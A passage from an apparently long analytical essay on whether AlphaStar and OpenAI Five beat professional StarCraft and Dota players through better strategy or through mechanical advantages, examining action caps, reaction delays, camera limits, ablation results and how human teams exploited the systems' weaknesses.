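Young calculates in *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* that AlphaStar's 200 years of play amount to just over ten million ten-minute games. Professionals practise six to nine hours a day, six days a week, and often have a decade or more of experience, according to a 2013 study by Thompson and colleagues. Ten years of this at eight hours a day is about 25,000 hours, or less than three years of non-stop play, so AlphaStar had practised about 70 times as much as such a professional.

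AlphaStar could also specialise in a single map. The Escapist points out that small maps lead to short, aggressive games, large maps with plenty of resources produce battles between big armies, and maps with long indirect routes encourage more flying units. A professional has to learn techniques that work on all of them, and those techniques are worth less when every game is played on the same map.

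AlphaStar and MaNa were more evenly matched in knowledge. DeepMind (2019) reports that AlphaStar could beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time just from imitating human games. MaNa could study human games too, but he couldn't prepare for AlphaStar specifically. Canaan and colleagues ask whether a human in his position should get to review many of the machine's games, read a summary of its most common openings or even inspect its source code.

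Discover's *Why StarCraft is the Perfect Battle Ground for Testing Artificial Intelligence* says AlphaStar had more computing power behind it than any earlier StarCraft bot. Comparing that power with a brain's is much harder. Canaan and colleagues consider comparisons based on energy, number of neurons, positions searched and money, and find problems with them. For example, it is hard to say how much of a player's energy goes to the game rather than to staying alive.

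Common sense helps a beginner more than it helped MaNa, because a beginner can use it to guess that a tank is dangerous, while MaNa already knew what every unit did.

Canaan and colleagues notice that people apply these standards unevenly. Sports use weight classes and drug bans to deal with differences in output, but treat most other differences as skill. Spectators praise a human player for staying calm or calculating further ahead, yet the same strengths can look unfair in a machine.

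Trying to remove every difference between the human and the computer leads to absurd results. To match a computer's search, a human chess player could be allowed extra boards for trying out moves. But if any outside aid counts as part of the player, the human could also use the computer's own program, and then one program would choose the moves for both sides. Alternatively, the rules could ban the computer from using any technique that looks like mere calculation. But every program is a set of instructions that someone could in principle follow on paper, so this ban would rule out any machine victory.

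Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human", with a full history of human experiences. They also conclude that success in a single game can't show that a machine has human-level intelligence. They think both conclusions hold even for chess and Go, where input and output matter much less. A person placed AlphaGo's stones, and few people would say that a robot arm would have made it a better Go player.

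### What a partly fair match can show

Canaan and colleagues accept that partly fair matches have value as benchmarks. Their impossibility argument is about whether a machine has human-level intelligence. A partly fair match can still help show whether AlphaStar beat MaNa through better strategy, because that narrower question doesn't require equality on all seven dimensions.

If AlphaStar chose better plans than MaNa because it had practised 70 times as much, its plans were still better. The extra practice would count against a claim that it learns as efficiently as a human, but not against a claim about how well it plays. The same goes for its computing power. An advantage in input or output is different, because it can win a game for a player with a worse plan. MaNa's lack of preparation also matters, since a plan that works once through surprise may be a bad plan in a rematch.

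An unfair match can be informative when the favoured side loses. OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming in August 2018 despite its advantages in perception, so the result is stronger evidence that the humans made better decisions in that game.

People planning new matches still choose which dimensions matter to them. Elon Musk has challenged T1, the League of Legends world champions, to play against Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. League of Legends is a five-a-side game similar to Dota. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reports that Grok would have to watch a monitor through a camera, with vision no sharper than a human's, and could react and click no faster than a professional. T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, wants equal reaction speeds so that judgement and positioning decide the match, according to NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*. He said the match would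 be meaningless if the AI could dodge every attack instantly.

As of April 2026, the match had no confirmed date. Its proposed rules cover input and part of output, but not the other five dimensions. A win for Grok would provide little evidence that it thinks like a person, but considerable evidence that it could make better decisions than T1. The main gap in the rules is precision, because limiting how fast Grok can click doesn't make its clicks less accurate.

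### Playing to a machine's strengths

Haomiao Huang worked on StarCraft programs long before AlphaStar. His *Skynet meets the Swarm* (2011) describes how a team at Berkeley built the Overmind, which won the first StarCraft AI competition in 2010. In one practice game, the Overmind played Vinyals, then a PhD student and the team's StarCraft expert. When Vinyals moved his anti-aircraft walkers slightly out of position for a few seconds, the Overmind's mutalisks flew through the gap and killed his workers.

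Huang's article treats control of units as part of the real contest and one of the hard problems a StarCraft program has to solve, along with running the economy and scouting. But Huang didn't think speed was enough, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Tale Of The Ultimate Starcraft AI* quotes the remark that speed "is no substitute for knowing the right thing to do".

Huang's 2019 defence of AlphaStar welcomed its use of its advantages as good for research on real-world problems. The title said that AlphaStar's strategies might be bad for StarCraft 2 but were great for AI.

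Playing to one's strengths is part of strategy. A coach who realizes that a very tall basketball team should pass the ball high has done something clever. AlphaStar may deserve a little less credit than that coach, because DeepMind gave different versions of it incentives to build different units. But it still had to learn how to use those units, including when to attack from several sides at once.

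Some StarCraft fans also thought the critics had a double standard. One complained that people call it the highest level of play when a Korean professional wins through superb control of marines, but call it stupid when an AI does the same with Stalkers. Another replied that a human needs rare talent and enormous practice to play that way, while a machine needs only a loose enough limit on its actions.

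The first fan has a point that AlphaStar's win was legitimate, since controlling Stalkers well breaks no rule of StarCraft. But a legitimate win can still be weak evidence of better planning, just as a tall team's win may reveal little about its coach. Huang's defence works better as an answer to people who thought AlphaStar's style made it bad research.

### Limits chosen to make the play interesting

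The commenter who proposed a long delay on all of AlphaStar's actions wanted to give up on fairness as the aim. They preferred limits that push the system towards a rich variety of strategies, so that its games are enjoyable to watch and interesting to analyse. A delay is also more practical because it is a single number, whereas matching a human in every respect takes a lot of measurement.

In the made-up battle between Red and Blue, a delay would force Blue to predict Red's actions instead of just reacting to them. Red's ten soldiers together do 100 points of damage a second. With a delay of 400 milliseconds, Blue has to order a soldier back when it still has 50 points of health, so that it retreats with 10. That works only if Red keeps shooting at the same soldier. If Red guesses what Blue is doing and switches targets, the soldier leaves the front line with 40 points of health that it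 could have used to protect the others. Anticipating an opponent is part of strategic skill, and the commenter expected the delay to encourage longer-term thinking in the same way, over periods from seconds to minutes.

Another commenter objected that nobody had designed all of StarCraft's interesting strategies. Players look for every edge, and the designers change the game when an edge spoils it. Forbidding the AI to use the edges it finds would give it different incentives from a human player. This is a fair description of how competitive games develop, but it can also support the delay. Blizzard would presumably weaken the Stalker if human professionals could control it as AlphaStar did, and limiting the AI is a way to keep the game balanced without changing it for everyone else.

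A more serious problem is that interesting play may not be useful to human players. They would like to learn from a machine's strategies, as TLO hoped to, and for that the machine needs roughly the same weaknesses they have. A system with a half-second delay might avoid close fights that a good human could win, and its most original ideas might be ways of coping with a handicap that no human has.

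## What happened when the limits were tightened

If AlphaStar and OpenAI Five won through mechanical advantage, they should have won less often under stricter limits. OpenAI more than doubled OpenAI Five's reaction time in the summer of 2018. DeepMind restricted AlphaStar to a camera view in January 2019, and by October it had also lowered the cap on AlphaStar's actions.

Both companies also kept training their systems, which can hide the effect of a limit. Suppose a system scores 70 for strategy and 80 for mechanics, and beats a professional who scores 140 in total. A new limit cuts its mechanics to 60, so its total falls to 130 and it loses. Another month of training then raises its strategy to 85, and it wins again with a total of 145. Someone who saw only the first and last matches would think the limit had made no difference, even though it had lowered the system's total by 20 points.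 The most informative tests therefore change the limit and keep everything else the same, including the amount of training.

### AlphaStar gets a camera

AlphaStar won all ten of its December 2018 games without having to move a camera. DeepMind then trained two new versions to find out how much this had mattered. One received details of every visible unit on the map, as before. The other had to move a camera and could see and act only within its view. Both first learned to imitate human games and then trained against the AlphaStar league for seven days.

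The camera version lagged at first but almost caught up. Both versions passed 7,000 on DeepMind's internal estimate of match-making rating (MMR), which StarCraft's ladder uses to rank players. One viewer in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* put the gap at about 200 points.

Vinyals and colleagues give a formula for converting such rating gaps into win rates. The chance that a player rated r beats a player rated s is about Φ((r − s)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a 200-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning. If AlphaStar's only advantage over TLO and MaNa had been a 200-point gain from seeing the whole map, it would have had only about a 1% chance of winning all ten games.

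This is good evidence for DeepMind's conclusion that the view of the whole map didn't decide the matches, because the two versions differed only in their interface. But both earned their ratings against other versions of AlphaStar. A camera is a bigger handicap against an opponent who attacks in several places at once, and a human professional may do that more cleverly than the versions in the league did. Nobody had checked that a rating of 7,000 in the league represented the same strength as 7,000 on the ladder. Another viewer recalled the team saying during the broadcast that it didn't know how strong its versions would be against humans.

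A later test showed more clearly that the camera hurt performance. Vinyals and colleagues took two versions trained only to imitate people, one with the camera and one without, and played each against the strongest built-in opponent they used for testing. The version without the camera won 96% of its games and the version with it won 87%, so the camera roughly tripled the number of losses. Reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap by letting the camera version learn where to look through trial and error, but neither version had that training.

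### How little one lost game proves

The camera version played MaNa once, live on the January broadcast, and lost. Viewers disagreed about how much the camera mattered. One wanted the thread's title to say that AlphaStar had gone 10–0 without a camera and 0–1 with it. Another replied that a 200-point difference was too small to mention in the title. The first viewer answered that losing the first game with a camera meant a huge difference between the two versions.

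One game can't show that the camera limit caused AlphaStar's loss. AlphaStar played six games against MaNa and lost only the one with the camera limit. If the limit had made no difference and AlphaStar's one loss had been equally likely to come in any of the six games, there would still have been a one-in-six chance of it coming in that game.

Even if the result wasn't luck, the camera may not have caused it. The version MaNa beat had trained for seven days, while the December league had run for 14. The difference in training was a little smaller than that, because the new version could train against strong opponents from its first day, but DeepMind itself called the new version a prototype. MaNa had also played five games against AlphaStar by then, and he won by repeating a manoeuvre that it handled badly. A version that could see the whole map might have handled it badly too.

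So the loss hardly weakens DeepMind's internal comparison, which was based on many more games. But it shows that a version rated above 7,000 in the league could lose to a human rated below it on the same scale, which is a reason to distrust the league's ratings as a guide to games against people.

### The October 2019 limits

DeepMind tested AlphaStar against people again that summer, on the public ladder, and published the results in October. AlphaStar was now limited to a camera view, acted with a delay, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

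The old cap had allowed 50 actions in five seconds. If DeepMind counted actions the same way both times, AlphaStar's fastest bursts were now less than half as fast. It could still take 264 actions in a minute, down from 300. The new cap therefore dealt with the critics' main complaint, which was about bursts.

It is less clear that the new cap held AlphaStar to human speed in battle. DeepMind explains that one of these actions can register as up to three on the game's own counter. If each registered as two, 22 actions in five seconds would be 528 actions per minute (APM). Korzekwa found that fast professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat. AlphaStar had to use some of its 22 actions to move the camera, which the game doesn't count, so its real peaks in battle were probably lower. But the cap would not stop Blue in the made-up battle, because Blue needs only seven well-timed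 retreats in 12.5 seconds.

Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's actions took effect about 110 milliseconds after it observed the game. AlphaStar also decided in advance when to look at the game again, and waited 370 milliseconds on average. An event at a random point in a wait of that length goes unnoticed for 185 milliseconds on average, so the typical response would take about 295 milliseconds.

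As in December, though, AlphaStar could choose to look more often in battle. If it waited only 100 milliseconds between looks, its average response would take 160 milliseconds. But 110 milliseconds of that delay applied only in live games, so AlphaStar had never practised with this handicap.

AlphaStar received only the owner, type and position of enemy units outside the camera's view. It still got some information that a human has to work out or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, the time until its next attack and the presence of units hidden underneath others.

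Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar never received information that a human couldn't in principle get through the camera. It could take some actions outside the camera's view, although he also said it couldn't. According to Vinyals and colleagues, only some actions, such as placing a building, needed a target on the screen, and AlphaStar could select units anywhere. They add that it didn't seem to take advantage of this, probably because it had learned from people who couldn't.

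According to TLO, who advised on the limits, the camera changed how AlphaStar played. He found that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar no longer always detected all of them, as should happen under a real restriction on attention.

### How well AlphaStar did on the ladder

AlphaStar's final version played 30 games with each race. The table shows its results and compares its speed with that of human players, in effective actions per minute as counted by the game. AlphaStar's figure comes first in each pair.

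| Race | Games won | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Average speed | Speed exceeded 0.1% of the time | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 187 v. 165 | 503 v. 739 | 587 v. 1,814 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 183 v. 174 | 487 v. 671 | 571 v. 873 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 211 v. 205 | 655 v. 1,259 | 823 v. 4,166 |

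About 90,000 people had a rank on the European server, so roughly 60 of them were rated above AlphaStar's Protoss and 215 above its Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues put TLO's rating at 6,334, slightly above those of all three versions of AlphaStar.

DeepMind emphasises that AlphaStar's peak action rates were much lower than the humans', but held-down keys probably inflate the human peaks, as they did in Korzekwa's sample. A rate of 4,166 actions a minute is 69 a second, and nobody can make decisions that fast.

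Averages are harder to inflate with short bursts, and AlphaStar's were slightly higher than humans'. It averaged 3% more effective actions with Zerg, 5% more with Terran and 13% more with Protoss, the race it did best with. None of these is a large advantage, though averages over whole games can still hide faster play during battles.

Even with these doubts, the ladder results are much better evidence of strategic skill than the December games. AlphaStar played at close to its opponents' average speed, had to manage a camera, and beat very good players with all three races. Its remaining mechanical advantages were mostly in precision. It could still always select the right unit in a crowd, although its aim within the camera's view was coarser than a human's.

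Training also improved AlphaStar a great deal while its limits stayed the same. The version that had only imitated people averaged a rating of 3,699. After 27 days in the league, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players, and after 44 days it averaged about 6,050. With its limits unchanged, AlphaStar must have gained those more than 2,300 points by making better use of the same number of actions. Some of the gain probably came from better control of its units and some from better plans, but the ratings don't show how much came from each.

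### Did the new limits make AlphaStar weaker?

Judging by its ratings, AlphaStar got worse between December and October. DeepMind had estimated the strongest version that played MaNa at nearly 7,000, and the final Protoss version reached 6,275 on the ladder. By the rating formula, a player with a lead of 725 points, about the gap here, wins 90% of games. Someone who thinks speed won the December games could attribute the drop to DeepMind slowing AlphaStar down.

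But the first rating came from games between programs and the second from games against people. The camera version that lost to MaNa also had a league rating above 7,000, so the league may have produced higher ratings. The task had also grown, from playing one race against the same race on one map in December to each version having to face all three races on four maps by October.

In ladder games against other Protoss players, the old match-up, AlphaStar's Protoss won 11 of 14, for a rating of 6,196. The wider range of opponents therefore doesn't seem to explain the drop, though 14 games are too few to be sure, and a version that has to prepare for three races gets less practice against each one.

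Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* quotes David Churchill, a computer scientist who runs StarCraft competitions for programs and reviewed DeepMind's paper. He said AlphaStar was not yet close to the level of a world champion. Many people had assumed in January that it soon would be, after it beat one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players 5–0. That disappointment fits the view that speed had made the December versions look better than they were. It also fits a simpler explanation, that ten games on one map had given a poor idea of how good AlphaStar was.

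### The BlizzCon games

AlphaStar also played some of the best professionals, including Serral, in November 2019 at BlizzCon, the annual convention held by StarCraft's publisher. Anyone attending could challenge it on computers in the convention's arcade, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019).

The surviving accounts of Serral's games come from fans. In a forum discussion that franzji (2019) joined, posters cite tweets by TLO as evidence that AlphaStar won 4–1. One poster says both sides played Zerg, while another says at least one side played Protoss. A poster in *Trap vs Serral Finals Dreamhack last chance* says AlphaStar won 3–0 with Protoss while acting and reacting more slowly than a human. Both scores could be right if the three Protoss games were among the five. A poster in *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three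 races* (2019) remembers Serral beating AlphaStar's Terran version before the convention.

If the 4–1 score is right, it is AlphaStar's best result against a human under the tighter limits. But if the two players were equally good, AlphaStar would still do at least that well about 19% of the time. The conditions also favoured AlphaStar. According to one of the posters, Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys, the keys a player assigns to groups of units and buildings. Professionals use hotkeys constantly and without thinking, so losing them would slow him down and cause mistakes. These games therefore reintroduced a mechanical gap just after DeepMind had tried to close it.

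A fan who watched a convention interview with TLO and DeepMind staff came away thinking that AlphaStar plays more strategically when its mechanical abilities are weaker. The fan wanted DeepMind to limit it further by keeping its action rate below a professional's and adding random errors to its aim. This is one viewer's summary, but DeepMind had tested a similar idea in a controlled experiment.

### Training AlphaStar with more and fewer actions

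Vinyals and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to see how much it matters. They used reinforcement learning to train versions of AlphaStar with different limits on their actions, giving each version the same amount of training. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, as in December 2018.

Each version then played 11,000 games against a fixed set of other AlphaStar versions, including 17 that DeepMind had trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early rush or flying units. The results are on a different scale from the ladder's, and zero on this scale is the rating of a program that never acts.

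| Cap compared with the normal one | Actions allowed in five seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | Unlimited | 1,392 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |

AlphaStar did about as well with its action cap halved as it did with the normal cap. Both versions faced the same opponents, many of which had presumably trained with twice as many actions as the slower version. This result is the best single piece of evidence that AlphaStar didn't need superhuman speed. The halved cap allowed eleven actions in five seconds, which the game's counter would show as 264 APM if each action registered as two, or 396 if each registered as three. The lower figure is well within the range of fast professionals in combat.

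Raising the cap made AlphaStar worse, which surprised DeepMind. The normal version was rated 148 points above the uncapped one, which means it would win roughly six games in ten against it. The uncapped version could do everything the normal one could, since nothing forced it to use its extra actions, so its lower rating must come from what it learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have spent its training refining its control of units instead of learning a variety of strategies. TLO had a similar impression of the versions he played before DeepMind lowered the cap.

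If that explanation is right, the result might not last, because with much more training the uncapped version could learn the same strategies and keep its better control. Each training run lasted ten billion steps, so the experiment doesn't show what longer training would do. Training the same version twice can also produce players of different strength, and the paper gives only one rating for each cap. Differences of more than 100 points over 11,000 games are too large to come from luck in individual games, but some of them could come from chance variation in training.

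The bigger problem is that the opponents were all programs. Suppose the uncapped version had practiced only with teleporting Stalkers. Another program could control its units just as precisely, so the uncapped version would gain little from its speed and would suffer for its lack of variety. MaNa couldn't match that control, so the same version might win every game against him. A version could therefore get a low rating in this experiment and still have a large advantage over humans.

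The halved cap is less open to this objection, because it shows that AlphaStar could learn to play just as well with fewer actions. But the comparison is with the October version, not the December ones. The December versions trained under a looser cap and may have learned to play in ways that depended on it. Slowing them down without retraining them could have made them play much worse.

DeepMind ran a second test of the cap with a version trained only to imitate people. This version played against itself under different caps, and the normal cap didn't reduce its chance of winning. The result mainly shows that 22 actions in five seconds are enough to play as humans do. Because this version had never practised winning through speed, the test can't show how much speed helped a version that had.

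### A slower OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's reaction time rose from about 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to about 200 milliseconds by its August match against commentators and former professionals. OpenAI saw no evidence that the change affected how the system played.

But the extra delay matters only when a hero has between 80 and 200 milliseconds to respond. Both versions could interrupt a spell that takes 400 milliseconds to cast, like Axe's in the earlier example, and only a delay longer than that would have stopped them.

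AlphaStar showed the same pattern when DeepMind tightened its action cap. Halving the cap barely changed its rating, but further cuts made the rating fall quickly. A test that covers only the range where the rating barely changes can make a limit look unimportant.

OpenAI didn't publish win rates for two versions that differed only in their delay, and its matches don't isolate the effect of the delay either. The system beat teams of staff and audience members in June, then lost both its matches at The International in August, when its reactions were slower. But the August opponents were also much stronger, and OpenAI had expanded the pool of heroes and kept training the system. By early 2019 it was beating professional teams with a delay of about 200 milliseconds, so a delay of that length didn't prevent it from winning.

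### Delays in other games

Researchers have tested reaction times more directly in other games. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained programs to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III. In this game, two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home, and players can send an opponent back to base by hitting them with a laser.

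The programs reacted faster and aimed better than people. The researchers reduced both advantages and found that they explained only part of the programs' success. They also trained versions with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players still won only 21% of games against them. This experiment is closer to the right test than anything OpenAI or DeepMind published for Dota or StarCraft, because people played against the slowed programs. But capture the flag involves much less long-term planning than StarCraft, and the delayed versions may still have aimed better than people.

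The result was different in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) found that the performance of standard learning methods dropped quickly when a program's reactions were delayed to a human level. They then added a second network that predicted the state of the game at the moment the program's action would take effect. With this addition, the program could compete with professional players despite the delay.

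The first drop may have causes besides the loss of an unfair advantage. A delayed program acts on old information, so a fighter that moves to where its opponent was 200 milliseconds ago will often miss. Humans have the same problem and learn to anticipate. A program that hasn't learned to do so may lose because of a weakness in its training that better methods can fix. The same could be true of any StarCraft or Dota system that got worse under a new limit.

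Delayed reactions matter less in racing. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe GT Sophy, Sony's program for the driving game Gran Turismo. It reacted much faster than a person, so they tested it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. It was still faster than the best humans in time trials, where each car drives alone. A driver on an empty track knows every corner in advance and can plan when to brake, so quick reactions help little. Driving among other cars would have been a harder test.

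How much a limit weakens a system's play therefore depends on the game and on whether the system has trained with the limit. Slow reactions are a far greater disadvantage in fighting games than in solo racing. StarCraft and Dota probably lie in between, since a tenth of a second can decide some battles but players can take their time over many other decisions.

### The comparison that is missing

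There is fairly good evidence that AlphaStar could play very well without the speed it had in December. It reached the top 0.2% of the ladder under a tighter cap, and halving that cap made no difference to its results against other programs. It beat grandmasters at roughly their own average speed, which is hard to explain if its only strength was fast clicking.

There is much weaker evidence that AlphaStar would have won its December games against MaNa under the October limits. MaNa played only one published game against a more restricted version, which had trained for a week, and he won. DeepMind never reported a rematch between him and the final version. The professionals AlphaStar met on the ladder played single games against an opponent they couldn't identify, and Serral played without his own hotkeys.

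To measure how much speed helped against humans, DeepMind would have needed to test two versions with the same training but different caps against the same professionals. It had already trained such versions for its ablation, but it reported their results only against other programs. OpenAI could have run the same test with delays of 80, 200 and 400 milliseconds. Speed would have been a poor explanation for the professionals' losses if they had done equally badly against the slow and fast versions. If they had beaten the slow one, critics would have had the controlled evidence they still lack.

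## How the machines coped with unfamiliar play

Strategic skill includes reading an opponent and changing plans, so a player's response to unfamiliar play should reveal it. This can be judged without measuring anyone's speed, because speed can't make up for building units that can't shoot at the enemy or falling for the same trick five times in a row. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both had trouble of this kind and lost games because of it.

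### How MaNa won the live game

In January 2019, MaNa played a new version of AlphaStar, which had to use a camera, live on DeepMind's broadcast. He needed time to build an army that could face AlphaStar's, and he got it with a Warp Prism, a flying transport:

1. MaNa loaded Immortals into the Warp Prism, flew them to AlphaStar's base and dropped them there to attack.
2. AlphaStar turned its army around and marched it home to deal with them.
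3. MaNa picked up the Immortals and flew them out of reach.
4. AlphaStar's army set off again, and MaNa brought the Immortals back.

AlphaStar's army kept marching back and forth instead of attacking. Meanwhile MaNa built the army that won him the game.

One viewer noted that AlphaStar followed the Warp Prism with three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units. A Phoenix, a fast fighter that can, could have chased it down. AlphaStar could easily have built one, since the same building produces both and a Phoenix takes fewer resources than an Oracle.

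AlphaStar responded to each Warp Prism raid by sending its army home. This was reasonable the first time, but by the third raid a good human player would probably have left some units behind or built a Phoenix. One viewer pointed out that AlphaStar's mistake was responding the same way every time.

AlphaStar's network had a memory that lasted through a game, so it could have learned to treat a fifth raid differently from a first. But it would have learned this only if its training opponents had often repeated such raids. This version had trained for only seven days, so we can't tell from this game what longer training would have fixed.

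### Scouting and changes of plan on the ladder

The version of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster had trained for much longer, but one StarCraft fan still complained that it didn't scout much, didn't switch to different kinds of units partway through a game, and sometimes made confused moves that a human wouldn't. The fan thought these weaknesses were too big to call it robust.

DeepMind published replays of all the ladder games, so anyone can check these claims, but the fan gave no counts. The experts were more positive, though about slightly different things. TLO praised AlphaStar's judgement of when to fight, and Weber thought the December versions gathered information by fighting constantly. A player can judge the army in front of it well without working out what the opponent will build next.

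AlphaStar may also have had little reason to scout because it controlled its Stalkers so well. But this would explain the December versions better than the ladder version, which had a tighter cap on its actions.

Vinyals and colleagues also used their 17 fixed-strategy programs to test how AlphaStar handled unfamiliar opponents. These programs had trained outside the league, and AlphaStar beat a growing share of them as its training went on. This is good evidence that the league made AlphaStar more robust. But the 17 programs were closely related to AlphaStar, which had also practised many human openings, so their strategies may not have been very new to it.

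On the ladder, DeepMind stopped testing the midpoint version after its anonymity was compromised, and spread the final version's games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to identify. This made sense for measuring a rating, but it prevented people from doing what MaNa had done in January.

### OpenAI Five's defeats in August 2018

OpenAI Five won its first private game against Team Secret in 17 minutes, then lost the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) quotes a tweet in which Brockman wrote that Secret had adjusted to the bots' style of play. OpenAI Five also lost to several non-professional teams the following week.

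Berner and colleagues list the lengths of the eight games that OpenAI Five played that month against Secret, the commentators' team and the two teams at The International. It won three, all in under 25 minutes, and lost five, all in more than 35. Early in its training, it had favoured big group fights over gathering resources, and it couldn't recover if the other team avoided those fights and got ahead. The match lengths aren't conclusive, because one-sided games end sooner and the humans surrendered in all three games they lost.

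OpenAI Five showed some odd priorities in its game against paiN Gaming. According to *Humans grab victory in first of three Dota 2 matches against OpenAI*, it kept going after Roshan, a powerful monster that drops an item that revives a dead hero. This sometimes helped, but at other times it left OpenAI Five's side of the map undefended. AI researcher Mike Cook thought the system was still very good from moment to moment but seemed bad at large-scale decisions. It did make some good strategic choices, such as sacrificing an isolated hero that humans might have tried and failed to save.

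OpenAI's training methods may explain the system's interest in Roshan. To help the system learn to kill the monster, OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, sometimes close to zero. A system trained this way might learn that it is often worth checking on Roshan.

The second game, against the Chinese stars, was a clearer test of planning. *OpenAI's Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* describes how one human gathered resources to strengthen his hero while his four teammates kept OpenAI Five busy. OpenAI Five didn't seem to react, and the hero eventually became strong enough to help destroy the AI's team. Cook called this a natural style for humans but "extreme long-term planning" for bots.

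The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018) blamed the defeat on a lack of strategic planning. Andrey Kurenkov, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought AI would need new systems for long-term thinking. Brockman disagreed. By then, OpenAI had set the half-life of rewards to 14 minutes, so a reward 14 minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one. The training therefore gave the system a reason to plan ahead.

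Later results supported Brockman. In October, OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium in two games that each lasted more than 48 minutes. By the end of its training, it avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. OpenAI achieved this with much more training and the same basic learning method.

The August defeats are also weak evidence of what that method could achieve, because OpenAI was changing the system in a hurry. Overnight between the two games at The International, engineers lowered the rewards for kills and gold, hoping the system would focus more on winning. The team had also made frantic adjustments to the learning rate in the days before the event, and Berner and colleagues list these among the project's bloopers.

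### The team that won ten games in a row

OpenAI's one-on-one bot had already shown that a system could beat professionals and still lose to odd tactics. Irpan recalls that people at The International in 2017 found all sorts of surprise strategies that worked against it. But OpenAI reports that one opponent tried unsuccessfully to distract the bot by sending couriers at it.

After OpenAI Five beat OG in April 2019, OpenAI said it didn't know how far the system had the same weakness, and invited the public to test it. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. Excluding games that the humans abandoned, it still lost only about 1%.

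Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, and one of them won ten games in a row. Luck can't explain that streak, because ten straight wins would be practically impossible for a team with the public's average 0.6% chance of winning each game. Even a team with a 50% chance in each game would win all ten only about once in 1,000 tries.

Few other teams won repeatedly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three others won three in a row, but this doesn't fit the totals from Berner and colleagues. Three wins for each of those teams and at least one for each of the remaining 25 winning teams would make at least 34, but only 32 wins were left after the ten-game streak.

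ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team did it:

- The players avoided group fights and pushed along one lane at a time, a tactic called split-pushing.
- They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before these could reach their base. In Dota, buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five struggled to destroy theirs.
- They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and then run away.
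- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its ancient, so they could destroy it quickly once it was exposed.

This plan avoided many of the fights where OpenAI Five's precision and teamwork mattered most and turned the game into a race to destroy buildings. OpenAI Five didn't adjust well. But not every winning team played this way. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand and the first to win, took 45 minutes and led by 34 kills to 24, so it must have fought often.

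The players who beat OpenAI Five were also very good. GamesBeat reports that the 115 winners had an average rating of 6,500 and that 63% held Dota's highest rank, Immortal. According to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot*, Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. An average team that had read about split-pushing would probably still have lost.

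Some of the weakness may have come from rules written by OpenAI's programmers rather than from what the system had learned. Those rules controlled which items OpenAI Five bought, and players need special items to reveal invisible heroes. Brockman called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change, but he said the system could still learn to handle invisibility.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

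A system that learns only by playing itself trains only against the strategies it uses. Canaan and colleagues recount Cook's 2018 warning that OpenAI Five might do badly in situations it had never met in self-play, such as unusual combinations of heroes. If its copies rarely split-pushed or put all their resources into one hero, it had little chance to learn how to respond to those strategies.

Even if a strategy comes up in training, it may be too rare for the system to learn a defence. Suppose opponents use a certain plan in one training game out of 1,000, and the system wins only 10% of those games. A defence that raised this to 90% would add only 0.08 percentage points to its overall win rate. If the defence also lowered its win rate in all other games by one percentage point, training would steer the system away from it. A human who found the plan could then use it in every game and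 win nine times out of ten.

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who keeps losing to paper learns to play scissors, the opponent switches to rock, and soon both are back where they started. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a similar cycle, so a system that trains only against its latest version may forget how to beat an older one.

Playing against past versions of itself helped prepare OpenAI Five for unfamiliar play. OpenAI also varied the heroes, their items and their starting strength so that the system would meet a wider range of situations. But games against past versions expose the system only to strategies those versions used, and varying the heroes doesn't produce an opponent who is determined to avoid fights.

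An experiment by Vinyals and colleagues shows that an AI can have a good rating even though it has forgotten how to beat some of its earlier versions. They trained one version of AlphaStar by pure self-play and another by a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. Against a fixed set of test opponents, the two had almost the same rating, 1,519 for pure self-play and 1,540 for the mixture. The researchers also measured how each version did against the past version of itself that it struggled with most. The mixture won 71% of these games on average and pure self-play only 46%, so the self-play version typically lost more often than it won against at least one predecessor.

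### How AlphaStar trained against exploiters

DeepMind's league was meant to find such gaps before humans did. It had three kinds of player:

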